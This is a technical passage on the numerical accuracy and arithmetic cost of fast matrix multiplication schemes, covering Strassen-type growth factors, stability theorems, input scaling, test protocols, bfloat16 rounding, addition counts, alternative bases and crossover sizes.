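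Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues (2006), in *Fast matrix multiplication is stable*, give a general way to count the extra bits needed. If f grows like n^c, reaching a fixed accuracy takes about c·log2 n bits more than the accuracy itself requires. In the max norm, c is 3.585 for Strassen's scheme and 4.085 for the first rational one. At n = 1,024, log2 n is 10, so the difference of 0.5 in c again means the rational scheme needs about five more bits.

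Demmel and colleagues use this formula to argue that the exact value of c has little effect on running time, because software can use as many bits as it needs and the extra time grows slowly. The argument is weaker for the fixed number formats built into a processor. Double precision has 53 significant bits, and losing five is often acceptable, but half precision has only 11.

The 2026 scheme, which is equivalent to the first rational one, nearly closes the gap, with 148 against Strassen's 144.

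### A different norm changes the ranking

The last column of the table uses another measure of the size of the inputs. The *2-norm* of A is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries. The derivation goes through as before, except that the weight of a sum such as a11 + a22 is now the length of its coefficient vector, √(1² + 1²) = √2, instead of 2. For Strassen's c11, the weights become

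```
p1:  √2 · √2 = 2
p4:   1 · √2 ≈ 1.41
p5:  √2 · 1  ≈ 1.41
p7:  √2 · √2 = 2

sum:  4 + 2√2  ≈  6.83
```

Two levels of Strassen's algorithm give 6.83², or about 46.6, in the 2-norm. The first rational scheme has 38.2, so it is more accurate than Strassen's by this measure, though it was half as good in the max norm. The 2026 scheme is the best in the table by the 2-norm and second to Strassen's in the max norm.

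The growth factor also depends on the norm used for the output error, which so far has been the largest error in any single entry. Measuring the error by its 2-norm as well gives growth factors of 109 for Strassen's scheme, 140 for the first rational scheme and 91 for the 2026 scheme. The first rational scheme again has a larger growth factor than Strassen's. A growth factor quoted without both norms is therefore incomplete.

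The 2-norm of a matrix is usually much larger than its max norm, so the smaller numbers in the 2-norm column don't mean that the guarantee is stronger. In the earlier example, with n = 1,024 and four levels of Strassen's scheme, the max-norm bound is about 1,700 times tighter if every entry of A and B is 1 or −1. If each matrix has a single entry of 1 and the rest are negligible, the 2-norm bound is about 600 times tighter. Both bounds are true, so someone with particular matrices can compute both and use the smaller one.

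Choosing between schemes is harder, because a tighter bound doesn't necessarily rank them correctly. When Dumas and colleagues measured the largest errors on random matrices, the ranking followed the 2-norm column, although the entries of such matrices are fairly similar in size. This is likely because the max-norm growth factor is calculated as if all the rounding errors add up without cancelling. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so their total is closer to the square root of the sum of their squares, which is how the 2-norm combines coefficients.

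### Same rank, different growth factor

A small change to Strassen's scheme shows how much the growth factor can vary while the rank stays the same. Choose a positive number s, multiply the second column of A by s, and divide the second row of B by s. The product AB doesn't change, because each entry is a_i1·b_1j + (s·a_i2)·(b_2j/s). Applying Strassen's scheme to the new matrices gives an equivalent scheme for the old ones, and the weights for c11 become

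```
p1 = (a11 + s·a22)(b11 + b22/s)         (1 + s)(1 + 1/s) = 2 + s + 1/s
p4 = s·a22 (b21/s − b11)                s (1 + 1/s)      = 1 + s
p5 = (a11 + s·a12) b22/s                (1 + s)/s        = 1 + 1/s
p7 = (s·a12 − s·a22)(b21/s + b22/s)     2s · 2/s         = 4

sum                                     8 + 2s + 2/s
```

With s = 1 the sum is 12, as before. With s = 2 it is 13, and with s = 100 it is 208. All of these schemes have seven products and satisfy the Brent equations exactly, so a search that scores only rank gives the one with 12 no better score than the others. Other changes of coordinates, which mix rows and columns as well as rescaling them, also preserve the number of products but change the coefficients that enter the growth factor.

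Published schemes vary in the same way. Ballard and colleagues generated 479 schemes with 20 products for multiplying a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix. For each scheme they recorded the number of non-zero coefficients, the growth factor, and the number of roundings per level (the 8 in Strassen's recurrence). The schemes had 208 different combinations of these three figures. The lowest growth factor was 32, and one scheme they kept for comparison had 132. No scheme had the lowest value for all three, so choosing one involves some compromise between accuracy and speed.

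In *Stability Improvements for Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Vermeylen and Van Barel (2023) examined schemes that AlphaTensor had found for ordinary numbers. One multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 products and has a growth factor of 136 in the max norm. They found another scheme that also uses 49 products but has a growth factor of 99. A reward based on rank is the same for both schemes, because rank is the number of products.

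Merely rearranging a scheme can change its growth factor. Swapping the tables L, R and P turns a scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix into one for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×3 matrix, or a 5×3 matrix times a 3×4 matrix. AlphaTensor's scheme with 47 products has growth factors of 112, 99 and 83 in these three arrangements, so an accuracy figure for one shape doesn't apply to the others.

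Strassen's own scheme can do better than 144 over two levels. The figure assumes the worst case at both levels, in which a block with factor 12 contains an entry with factor 12. But c12 and c21 have a factor of only 4. Swapping the two columns of B before the inner multiplication, and swapping the columns of the result back afterwards, moves the heavy entries to the light positions. Ballard and colleagues describe a version of this idea, due to D'Alberto, that makes the swap inside p1, p3 and p4 only. The top-left entry of the c11 block then gets

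```
p1 (swapped)       4 · 4  = 16
p4 (swapped)       2 · 4  =  8
p5 (not swapped)   2 · 12 = 24
p7 (not swapped)   4 · 12 = 48

sum                         96
```

The other three entries in that block and all four in c22 are also 96, and the entries in c12 and c21 are lower. This reduces the two-level growth factor from 144 to 96 without any extra multiplications or additions. 144 is therefore a fair baseline only for schemes that repeat the same step at every level.

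### The stability theorems

A year after Strassen published his method, Brent (1970) derived the first error bound for it in *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication*. The growth factor of 12 comes from this work. Brent concluded that the method is stable, but in a weaker sense than usual.

Bini and Lotti (1980), in *Stability of fast algorithms for matrix multiplication*, extended the analysis to other recursive schemes for square matrices. They assumed that the coefficients are powers of 2, so that multiplying by them causes no rounding error, and that the recursion continues down to single numbers. They also showed that, with such coefficients, no scheme equivalent to Strassen's has a max-norm growth factor below 12.

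Demmel and colleagues removed the restriction on coefficients and allowed the scheme to change from level to level. They call a method stable if it satisfies the norm-wise bound with f growing no faster than a fixed power of n. By this definition, every recursive scheme of the type in this section is stable, because the growth factor raised to the power log n is a power of n.

They also proved that requiring stability doesn't limit the exponent. If some method multiplies n×n matrices in about n^ω operations, then for any η > 0 there is a stable method that takes about n^(ω+η). The proof uses Raz's earlier result that any method built from additions, subtractions and multiplications can be rewritten as tables L, R and P, increasing its size by at most a constant factor. A large enough block size in the recursion then brings the exponent within η of ω, and the error bound for recursive schemes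 applies to the resulting method.

This theorem covers methods discovered after 2006. For example, OpenAI's bound of 9/4 on the exponent implies that stable methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. But f may grow like a very high power of n, and that power can depend on η. The theorem shows that speed and stability are compatible in principle, but not that any particular fast method is accurate enough to use.

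Ballard and colleagues adapted the analysis to rectangular schemes and to the small number of levels used in practice. They also combined the coefficients more carefully. Earlier bounds counted the non-zero coefficients and then multiplied by the largest ones, which makes the bound looser than necessary when a scheme contains fractions. For a scheme that multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×2 matrix and has coefficients of ½, the more careful calculation lowered the growth factor from 125 to 89. Papers of different dates may define the growth factor differently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing values.

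The effect of an *alternative basis* on the error bound is unsettled. An alternative basis is a change of coordinates applied once before and once after the whole recursion, so that each level needs fewer additions. Schwartz, Toledo and colleagues state that it leaves the growth factor unchanged, which would give 12 for Strassen's scheme in the max norm, but Dumas and colleagues could not reproduce the proof. Their own bound, which multiplies the growth factor by the norms of the coordinate changes at every level, is 80. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't contradict each other, but until someone settles the question, 80 is safer for anyone who needs a guarantee.

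### Accuracy entry by entry

All of these theorems compare the error with the largest entries of A and B, so they allow Strassen's scheme to lose small results, as it did in the earlier three-digit example. The ordinary method's entry-wise bound protects such results. Consider

```
A =  1  1        B =  z  1        AB =  2z  2
     1  1             z  1              2z  2
```

where z = 10^−10. In the ordinary method, c11 = z + z, and double precision computes this without any error. Strassen's scheme has p1 = 2·(1 + z), p5 = 2 and p4 = p7 = 0, so it computes c11 as 2·(1 + z) − 2. The computer has to store 1 + z in about 16 digits, which leaves only about six for z.

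Ballard and colleagues use matrices of this form to show why scaling can matter. Rescaling the columns of B repairs this example, but other matrices need a different kind of scaling.

The example is a problem for applications because all its entries are positive. When the ordinary method multiplies matrices without negative entries, its entry-wise bound limits the relative error of every result to about n·ε, however small the result is. Someone working with probabilities, where a value of 10^−10 may be the one that matters, loses this guarantee by switching to Strassen's method. Strassen's method lacks the guarantee even for multiplication by the identity matrix, which the ordinary method does without error.

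No search can find a fast scheme that satisfies the entry-wise bound, because Webb Miller proved in 1975 that any method satisfying it needs at least n³ arithmetic operations, as Demmel and colleagues recount. Ballard and colleagues point out that even one level of a fast scheme loses the bound. This happens because a fast scheme brings in entries that it later cancels. In Strassen's formula for c11, for instance, b22 appears in three of the four products although c11 doesn't depend on it, and it leaves a rounding error proportional to its size.

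Miller's theorem gives a quick check on announcements. If someone claims that a method takes fewer than n³ operations and matches the ordinary method's accuracy in every entry, at the same precision and for all inputs, the claim is false. They may have measured equal accuracy only on the matrices they tried, or used higher precision internally.

### What a stable method guarantees

Many users never need entry-wise accuracy. Programs that solve linear systems and similar problems spend much of their time multiplying blocks of matrices, and their own error bounds are often already norm-wise. LAPACK is a standard library of such programs. According to its user guide on Netlib, if LAPACK uses a reasonably implemented fast matrix multiplication method, all but one group of the error bounds in the guide's chapter still hold, though with a somewhat larger constant. The routines that improve a solution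 by repeated correction may also need more steps. Brent later commented that Strassen's method is stable enough for the standard multiplication routines that libraries like LAPACK rely on.

A scheme can be called "stable" whether its growth factor is small or large. The schemes with growth factors of 12 and 208 are both stable, as are all the schemes in the table. A usable guarantee requires the value of f for the user's matrix size and number of levels, multiplied by the ε of their number format.

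In a low-precision format, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. The example with n = 1,024 and four levels of Strassen's scheme had f of about 98 million. In half precision ε is about 0.0005, so the bound allows an error of nearly 48,000 times ‖A‖·‖B‖ if the computer does every step in that format. The entries of C can't exceed 1,024 times ‖A‖·‖B‖, so even a matrix of zeros would satisfy the bound. The ordinary method's bound is 512 times ‖A‖·‖B‖, which is also weak but rules out some wrong answers. Real errors are usually far smaller than either bound, but establishing that takes measurements.

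## Measuring accuracy and replacing an inaccurate scheme

Measuring the error in a computed matrix product requires a reference much closer to the exact answer than the result being tested. Ballard and colleagues compute this reference by multiplying the same matrices with the ordinary method in quadruple precision, which keeps about 34 digits. The reference's rounding errors are then far too small to affect a test of double-precision results.

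### A test protocol

Their comparison of schemes for multiplying a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix is a good template. They ran every scheme with one to six levels of recursion on 100 random pairs of matrices, with A of size 4,096×256 and B of size 256×2,187, and recorded the largest error over the 100 pairs at each level. The sizes divide evenly at all six levels, so padding with zeros doesn't affect the results.

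For each run, the tester should report two numbers:

```
norm error   =  largest |error in c_ij|  /  ( ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε )

entry error  =  largest value of
                |error in c_ij|  /  ( (|a_i1|·|b_1j| + … + |a_in|·|b_nj|) · ε )
```

The tester can compare the norm error directly with f, the factor in the error bound. If the error is larger than f, the program has a bug or does part of its arithmetic in lower precision than the tester assumed.

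The entry error shows whether small results are accurate, and for the ordinary method it is at most about n. Ballard and colleagues divide by |c_ij| instead, which gives the same measure up to the factor ε when no entry of A or B is negative. With mixed signs, an exact result can be close to zero because its terms cancel, and then even the ordinary method has a large relative error. Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps this cancellation from inflating the measured error.

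The ordinary method should also run on every input in the same precision, as a baseline. Most of the inputs below come from Ballard and colleagues:

| Input | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Normal entries, or uniform between −1 and 1 | Typical errors with mixed signs |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Sums that grow instead of cancelling |
| As above, with the right half of A and the top half of B divided by n² | Large columns of A that meet small rows of B, and the reverse |
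| As above, with the top-right quarter of A multiplied by n² and the left half of B divided by n² | Rows of A and columns of B with very different sizes |
| 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere | Small results that rescaling can't protect |
| Matrices from the intended application | The errors the user will actually get |

Small whole numbers are a poor test of accuracy, though they are useful for finding bugs in the code. Double precision stores whole numbers up to 2^53 exactly, so Strassen's scheme makes no rounding errors on small ones and looks perfectly accurate.

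### Why normal matrices are not enough

In a matrix of a million independent normal entries, the largest is only about five times the typical size, so a norm-wise guarantee is nearly as good as an entry-wise one. Fast schemes can be inaccurate when an entry of the product AB is tiny compared with the largest entries of A and B, but multiplying random normal matrices produces few such entries.

Mixed signs can also hide differences between schemes. Ballard and colleagues tested three of their best schemes for multiplying a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix. The schemes' errors were practically indistinguishable when the matrix entries were between −1 and 1, but clearly differed when the entries were between 0 and 1. This is probably because a sum such as a11 + a22 is always larger than either entry when both are positive, while entries with opposite signs partly cancel.

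The scheme with growth factor 132 had the largest errors on both kinds of input, as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the errors less well among the good schemes. A scheme with a growth factor of 32 and 13 roundings per level had larger errors on the positive matrices than one with a growth factor of 34 and 14 roundings, even though both of its numbers are lower and lower is better. A small difference in growth factor is therefore a weak reason to prefer one scheme to another.

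### Predicted and measured rankings

The max-norm growth factor also doesn't seem to fully capture the accuracy of 2×2 schemes, many of which reach the minimum of 12, according to *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). The paper's plots cover matrices with 32 to 512 rows, with errors between about 10^−14 and 10^−11. Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme has the largest errors, followed by Strassen's own scheme, the paper's new variant and the ordinary method.

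In their longer 2025 paper, Dumas and colleagues tested accuracy on uniform, normal and ill-conditioned matrices. (A matrix is ill-conditioned if small changes to it can greatly change the solution of a linear system that uses it.) They report that their 2×2 variant is more accurate in practice than earlier schemes with seven products.

In 2026, Dumas and colleagues added the two rational 4×4 schemes with 48 products to their experiment. As noted earlier, the measured errors followed the 2-norm ranking. The newer 4×4 scheme was almost always the most accurate, although Strassen's scheme has a slightly lower max-norm growth factor.

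The 2-norm growth factor looks like the better predictor, at least on the matrices tested. The 2026 experiment used only normal matrices, which are the easy case. It also measured only the largest error in the output, so it gives little information about the accuracy of small entries. The team tested its own schemes, but it has published the coefficients and code, so anyone can rerun the comparison on harder inputs.

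### Rescaling the inputs

If a scheme does badly only on badly scaled matrices, rescaling the matrices may be enough, and the scheme can stay as it is. Ballard and colleagues give this example, with z a small positive number:

```
A =  1  z        B =  z  z        AB =  2z  2z
     1  z             1  1              2z  2z
```

Take z = 0.0001 and a machine that keeps three digits. The ordinary method computes c12 as 1·z + z·1 = 0.0002, which is exact. Strassen's scheme computes

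```
p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)  =  0.0001 − 1    =  −0.9999   →  −1.00
p5 = (a11 + a12) b22  =  (1 + 0.0001)  =   1.0001   →   1.00

c12 = p3 + p5  =  0
```

The relative error is 100%. The two columns of A have very different sizes, and so do the rows of B, but each large column meets a small row. *Inside scaling* evens them out. It multiplies column k of A by a number d_k and divides row k of B by the same number, which leaves AB unchanged. The choice

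```
d_k  =  √( largest entry in row k of B  /  largest entry in column k of A )
```

gives the column and the row the same largest entry. (Sizes count here, not signs.) In the example, d_1 = √z = 0.01 and d_2 = 1/√z = 100, so every entry of both scaled matrices is 0.01. Strassen's scheme now gives

```
p3 = 0.01 · (0.01 − 0.01)  =  0
p5 = (0.01 + 0.01) · 0.01  =  0.0002

c12 = 0.0002
```

which is correct. The error bound contains the product ‖A‖·‖B‖, and scaling has reduced that product from 1 to 0.0001, about the size of the results themselves.

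*Outside scaling* instead divides each row of A and each column of B by its largest entry, multiplies the scaled matrices, and then multiplies the rows and columns of the result by the same factors. The error in c_ij then depends on the largest entries in row i of A and column j of B, rather than on the largest entries in the whole matrices. This fixes the example from the stability theorems, where one column of B was tiny, but it doesn't help with the example above, because every row of A and every column of B already has a largest entry of 1.

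A program can alternate the two kinds of scaling. Ballard and colleagues prove that each further step either improves the error bound or leaves it unchanged, and that the improvements diminish. The result can depend on which kind comes first, and neither order is always better. Rounding the scaling factors to powers of 2 prevents rounding errors in the scaling itself, barring overflow and underflow.

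They tested this on 2,000×2,000 matrices, again with 100 pairs and up to six levels of Strassen's scheme. When large columns of A were multiplied by small rows of B, inside scaling alone left relative errors several orders of magnitude above the best result. Inside scaling followed by outside scaling worked, as did two rounds of outside then inside scaling. On the input with unequal rows and columns, outside scaling alone did well, but inside scaling alone failed. They advise anyone who knows nothing about the matrices to repeat outside and inside scaling.

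Some matrices defeat all of these methods:

```
A = B =  1  z        AB =  1 + z²    2z
         z  1              2z        1 + z²
```

Every row and column already has a largest entry of 1, so neither kind of scaling changes anything, and Strassen's scheme again computes 2z from 1 + z and z − 1. Miller's theorem implies that such cases exist. Scaling takes only about n² operations, so if it always restored entry-wise accuracy, Strassen's scheme with scaling would meet the entry-wise bound in fewer than n³ operations for large n, which the theorem rules out.

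Scaling also takes time. On a single processor core, one level of Strassen's scheme became faster than the ordinary method at about 2,500 rows without scaling and about 3,500 rows with two scaling steps. Ballard and colleagues had not fully optimised the scaling code, so a careful implementation might add less time.

### Using fewer levels

The simplest remedy for a scheme that is inaccurate on ordinary data is to stop the recursion earlier, because measured errors rise with the number of levels, as the bound predicts. Stopping earlier also saves fewer multiplications, so the gain in accuracy has to be weighed against that loss. Ballard and colleagues compare schemes by dividing the growth factor by the square of the number of block columns in A. The result is the factor by which the main term of the max-norm bound exceeds that of the ordinary method.

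| Scheme | Multiplications, as a share of the ordinary method's | Bound, compared with the ordinary method's |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, one level | 87.5% | 3 times |
| 3×3 scheme with 23 products | 85.2% | 3.2 times |
| Strassen's, two levels | 76.6% | 9 times |
| More accurate rational 4×4 scheme (2026) | 75% | 9.25 times |
| First rational 4×4 scheme (2025) | 75% | 18 times |
| Smirnov's 3×3 by 3×6 scheme with 40 products | 74.1% | 48 times |

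The 3×3 scheme saves slightly more multiplications than one level of Strassen's, with almost the same error bound. Smirnov's scheme seems a poor choice in its published form, because it saves only slightly more multiplications than two levels of Strassen's and its error bound is about five times larger. Someone who only needs to multiply moderately large matrices could use two levels of Strassen's and lose very little speed.

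Smirnov's scheme has a better exponent than Strassen's, so it may be worth repairing. Dumas and colleagues included it in their 2025 work on finding more accurate equivalent schemes, and tested the accuracy of both it and the 2×2 schemes.

### Finding a more accurate equivalent scheme

A program can also keep a scheme's products and change their coefficients. The least disruptive way is to permute rows and columns differently in different branches of the recursion, as D'Alberto did for Strassen's scheme. Using three variants, Ballard and colleagues did this for a 3×2 by 2×3 scheme with 15 products and reduced the two-level growth factor from 400 to 352. This adds no arithmetic, but in this case it improves the bound by only 12%.

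A bigger improvement requires a search through all the equivalent schemes. As in the test for rational coefficients, each choice of three invertible matrices X, Y and Z gives another scheme with the same rank. For 4×4 matrices, X, Y and Z have 48 entries to vary. Dumas and colleagues searched in two stages to produce their 2026 scheme from the first rational one.

The first stage minimises a smoother relative of the growth factor. The max-norm growth factor is awkward to minimise because absolute values and the choice of the worst output put kinks in it. The smoother quantity is

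```
γ₂  =  sum over products t of   |L_t| · |R_t| · |P_t|
```

where |L_t| is the length (2-norm) of the product's coefficient vector for A, and similarly for B and the outputs. In Strassen's scheme, p1 has two coefficients of size 1 in each table and contributes √2·√2·√2 ≈ 2.83. Each of the other six products contributes 2, so γ₂ is about 14.83. Over two levels it is 14.83², or about 220.

This quantity is an upper bound on the growth factor that uses the 2-norm for both inputs and output. For the first rational 4×4 scheme, γ₂ is about 210.5. The first stage ends at a scheme where γ₂ is 64·(1 + √2), or about 154.5, which is the smallest value in the first scheme's family.

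For 2×2 schemes, Dumas and colleagues also solved the minimisation exactly within a restricted family. A numerical search suggested that the tables L, R and P should have equal norms. Assuming this reduced the problem from nine unknowns to three, few enough to solve exactly with algebra.

The scheme at the minimum may have few zero coefficients and so need many additions. The second stage therefore makes the coefficients sparser, using only *orthogonal* changes of coordinates (rotations and reflections). These don't change the length of a vector, so every |L_t|, |R_t| and |P_t|, and therefore γ₂, stays the same.

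One such reflection subtracts half the sum of four coefficients from each of them. Applied to the coefficients of a11, a21, a31 and a41 in a product, it can do this:

```
( 1,  1,  1, −1 )   →   ( 0,  0,  0, −2 )
```

Both vectors have length 2, but the first needs three additions and the second needs none. The sum of the absolute values falls from 4 to 2, so this step can also improve the max-norm growth factor.

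The same reflection has to apply to all 48 products, and it makes some of them denser. For example, it turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, −½, −½, −½). Dumas and colleagues therefore tried random sequences of simple reflections to find ones that made the tables sparser overall.

The two stages roughly halved the max-norm growth factor, from 288 to 148, but the more accurate scheme needs more arithmetic. Each level takes 284 operations on blocks (256 additions and 28 multiplications or divisions by powers of 2), compared with 230 for the first rational scheme. The leading constant in the operation count rises from 8.1875 to 9.875, so very large matrices need about 21% more operations.

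The replacement also has to go through the earlier checks. Its coefficients include halves and quarters so, like the scheme it replaces, it needs a ring that contains ½.

Vermeylen and Van Barel instead look for *parameter families*, which are schemes with free numbers in their coefficients that remain correct when those numbers change. They then minimise the max-norm growth factor over the free numbers and round the best values to the nearest powers of 2. Every scheme in the family is correct, so this rounding doesn't break the scheme, whereas rounding the coefficients one by one could. Some of these families also include schemes that no change of coordinates would give. Families are hard to find, and a search within one can miss better schemes outside it.

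### Whether an alternative basis loses accuracy

An alternative basis can recover much of the extra cost. In the 2026 scheme, one of the 48 sums of A's entries is a combination of three others:

```
s48  =  s41 − s44 + s45
```

If a program computes the first 47 sums for every level before the recursion starts, each level needs only two additions to produce the last sum. The same method works for B and for the outputs, so each level needs six additions in total and the leading constant falls to 7. The first rational scheme also reaches 7 this way, so the more accurate scheme's leading constant is no higher in this form. The constant is a good guide to the total number of operations only for enormous matrices, because the number of operations in the change of coordinates grows almost as fast as the rest.

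The effect on the error is less clear. On their own, the sparse tables in the middle of an alternative-basis method don't multiply matrices, so the usual bound on the size of intermediate results doesn't carry over directly. The changes of coordinates before and after the recursion also add rounding errors.

For the 2×2 case, *Alternative basis matrix multiplication is fast and stable* (Schwartz, Toledo and colleagues, February 2026) implies a growth factor of 12, while the weaker bound by Dumas and colleagues gives 80. The gap compounds with each level, so after four levels the main terms of the two bounds differ by a factor of (80/12)^4, or nearly 2,000.

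In the 2026 experiment, the alternative-basis version of the 48-product scheme was about as accurate as the direct version, and Dumas and colleagues count both among the most accurate schemes they tested. This makes a practical loss of accuracy close to the weaker bound unlikely on normal matrices. The experiment can't show that the stronger theorem is correct, because a worst case may require specially chosen matrices. Someone who only needs typical accuracy can run the test protocol on both versions.

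### Low-precision formats

Ballard and colleagues ran their fast schemes in double precision, and the errors that Dumas and colleagues plot are also at double-precision level. Neural networks often use much shorter formats, such as *bfloat16*. This format keeps only 8 significant bits, so ε is 2^−8, or about 0.004. Changing ε isn't enough to apply double-precision results to bfloat16, because of how chips handle short formats.

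Chips that multiply bfloat16 matrices commonly add the products in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. A bfloat16 number has 8 significant bits, so the product of two has at most 16 and is exact in the 32-bit format. The ordinary method therefore rounds only during the additions. Strassen's scheme has to form sums such as a11 + a22 before multiplying. If the chip's multiplier accepts only bfloat16, the program must first round each sum to 8 significant bits.

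Counting only these new roundings for one level of Strassen's scheme gives a simple comparison. In the formula for c11, p1 and p7 each have two rounded factors, and p4 and p5 each have one. With blocks of size m = n/2, the errors add up to at most

```
p1      4 · 2m  =   8m
p4      2 · m   =   2m
p5      2 · m   =   2m
p7      4 · 2m  =   8m

total  20m  =  10n     (times ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε)
```

For n = 1,024 and ε = 2^−8, this bound is 40 times ‖A‖·‖B‖. The ordinary method's bound with 32-bit additions is n²·2^−24, or 0.0625, times ‖A‖·‖B‖. One level of recursion therefore makes the bound about 640 times larger, compared with about 3 times when all the arithmetic uses one format. The actual errors will usually be well below both bounds, but the new roundings occur with every kind of data, including normal matrices.

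A program could keep each sum in 32 bits, but then it couldn't use the fast bfloat16 multiplier. It could also split each sum into two bfloat16 numbers, one for the leading digits and one for the rest. Each product with one split factor would then take two multiplications instead of one, which adds far more multiplications than the one in eight that Strassen's scheme saves.

A neural network may tolerate errors of this size, so the bound alone doesn't rule out fast schemes in bfloat16. Anyone who claims that a fast scheme works in bfloat16 should test it in that format on the chip in question and report how the program stores the block sums. Double precision is accurate enough for the reference product, and one or two levels of recursion are enough to show whether rounding the block sums causes trouble.

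## Counting additions and finding the size at which a method pays

Once a scheme is correct and accurate enough, the next check is how much arithmetic it takes. Comparing two methods at a particular size requires both the exponent and the *leading constant*, the number that multiplies the power of n. The constant depends on the number of additions at each level of recursion.

### The leading constant

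Suppose a scheme splits each matrix into k×k blocks and uses r products, plus s additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed coefficients. Each of those s operations acts on a block of (n/k)² numbers. If F(n) is the total number of operations for n×n matrices, then

```
F(n)  =  r · F(n/k)  +  s · (n/k)²,        F(1) = 1
```

To solve this, try F(n) = α·n^e − β·n² with e = log_k r. The first term satisfies the recurrence without any additions, because r·(n/k)^e = n^e. The second term accounts for the additions if β·(r − k²) = s, and F(1) = 1 then requires α = 1 + β. So

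```
F(n)  =  ( 1 + s/(r − k²) ) · n^e   −   s/(r − k²) · n²
```

Strassen's scheme has k = 2, r = 7 and s = 18, which gives a leading constant of 1 + 18/3 = 7. For n = 8 the full formula gives 7·343 − 6·64 = 2,017, the same count as before.

Winograd's variant also has seven products but takes only 15 additions, so its constant is 1 + 15/3 = 6. It saves additions by computing some sums once and reusing them:

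```
s1 = a21 + a22     s2 = s1 − a11     s3 = a11 − a21     s4 = a12 − s2
t1 = b12 − b11     t2 = b22 − t1     t3 = b22 − b12     t4 = t2 − b21

p1 = a11·b11    p2 = a12·b21    p3 = s4·b22    p4 = a22·t4
p5 = s1·t1      p6 = s2·t2      p7 = s3·t3

u2 = p1 + p6       u3 = u2 + p7       u4 = u2 + p5
c11 = p1 + p2      c12 = u4 + p3      c21 = u3 − p4      c22 = u3 + p5
```

Counting the non-zero entries of L, R and P would give 24 additions here and a constant of 9. The tables therefore give only an upper limit on s, and the actual number depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for shared sums. Winograd's variant has a lower constant than Strassen's scheme but is less accurate, because its growth factor is larger.

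### Additions in the 4×4 schemes

When both are written out directly, AlphaEvolve's original 4×4 scheme takes 1,264 additions and two levels of Strassen's scheme take 318. With r = 48 and k = 4, the 1,264 additions alone give a leading constant of 40.5.

The figure of 318 can also be reduced. Running Strassen's scheme recursively takes 18 additions of four-number blocks at the outer level and 18 additions of single numbers within each of the seven products, for a total of 4·18 + 7·18 = 198. Winograd's variant takes 165. Treated as 4×4 schemes with 49 products, the two have leading coefficients of 1 + 198/33 = 7 and 1 + 165/33 = 6, the same as in their 2×2 forms.

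A lower figure of 132 additions for optimised two-level Strassen has also circulated. It equals 4·12 + 7·12, so it is based on 12 additions per level. That count is for a version that uses an alternative basis, and it excludes the additions needed to change the basis.

For the rational 48-product scheme, Dumas and colleagues start from tables with 960 non-zero coefficients. Computing entry by entry would take 1,216 operations. Their software searches for shared sums and reduces this to 315 operations, with 289 additions or subtractions and 26 multiplications or divisions by powers of 2. This lowers the leading constant from 39 to 10.84.

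The 230 operations quoted earlier for this scheme, with a constant of 8.19, have weaker support. The July 2026 version of the paper prints the 315-operation program and says that preliminary work on equivalent schemes suggests 8.19 "may be achievable". Dumas and colleagues give 8.19 as the scheme's constant in their paper on the more accurate variant, dated two days later. The count that readers can verify line by line is 315, from the printed program. By that count, the first rational scheme takes more arithmetic than the more accurate variant, whose printed program has 284 operations.

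### How an alternative basis works

Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz introduced alternative bases for matrix multiplication in 2017, as a way to move additions out of the recursion. For Winograd's variant, one suitable change of basis replaces a single entry in each input matrix:

```
before:   w = a21 + a22 − a11   replaces a21
          z = b22 − b12 + b11   replaces b12

p1 = a11·b11            p5 = (a11 + w)(b22 − z)
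p2 = a12·b21            p6 = w·z
p3 = (a12 − w)·b22      p7 = (a22 − w)(z − b11)
p4 = a22·(z − b21)

d1 = p1 + p2     d2 = p3 − p7     d3 = p4 + p5     d4 = p1 + p5 + p6 + p7

after:    c11 = d1     c12 = d4 + d2     c21 = d4 − d3     c22 = d4
```

The middle part has 12 additions, which gives a constant of 1 + 12/3 = 5. The program applies the "before" step to the whole matrix, then to each of its four blocks, and so on down. It then runs the entire recursion in the new basis and applies the "after" step.

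These changes of basis take six additions per level on quarter-size blocks, or 1.5·n²·log2 n operations in total. For n = 1,024 that is about 16 million operations, about 1% of the 1.4 billion in the recursion. For n = 4 it is 48, which raises the count from 132 to 180, more than the 165 of Winograd's variant without a change of basis.

The 48-product scheme's alternative basis uses 47 precomputed sums instead of the 16 blocks of a matrix, so 47 replaces k² in the formula. Six additions remain per level, so the constant is 1 + 6/(48 − 47) = 7.

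Here the change of basis takes many operations, which the leading constant leaves out. According to Dumas and colleagues, the number is (312/31)·(n^2.777 − n²) for the first rational scheme. For n = 1,024, the total including the change of basis is about 2.71 billion operations, only 2% fewer than the 2.75 billion of the direct program with a constant of 10.84. Winograd's variant takes 1.69 billion and the ordinary method 2.15 billion. If the program stored the transformed matrices whole, each would also have 47^5, or about 229 million, entries instead of about one million.

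### The crossover size

Suppose one method takes c1·n^(e1) operations and a rival takes c2·n^(e2), and the first has the smaller exponent but the larger constant. Setting the two equal gives the *crossover size*, above which the first method is cheaper:

```
n  =  (c1/c2)^(1/δ),      where δ = e2 − e1
```

The gap δ between Strassen's exponent and that of the 48-product scheme is only about 0.01487, so 1/δ is about 67. Taking the ratio of the constants to the 67th power makes the crossover size extremely sensitive to small changes in either constant:

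| Version of the 48-product scheme | Constant | Overtakes Winograd's variant (6) at n ≈ | Overtakes alternative-basis Strassen (5) at n ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative basis, leading term only | 7 | 32,000 | 7 billion |
| Alternative basis, including the basis change | 7 | 3·10^13 | 6·10^17 |
| Direct, 230 operations | 8.19 | 1.2 billion | 3·10^14 |
| Direct, 315 operations | 10.84 | 2·10^17 | 4·10^22 |

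Counting the change of basis raises the crossover size from 32,000 rows, which looks almost practical, to 3·10^13, where a matrix would have about 10^27 entries. The 230-operation version overtakes Winograd's variant at a much smaller size, despite its larger constant, because it needs no change of basis.

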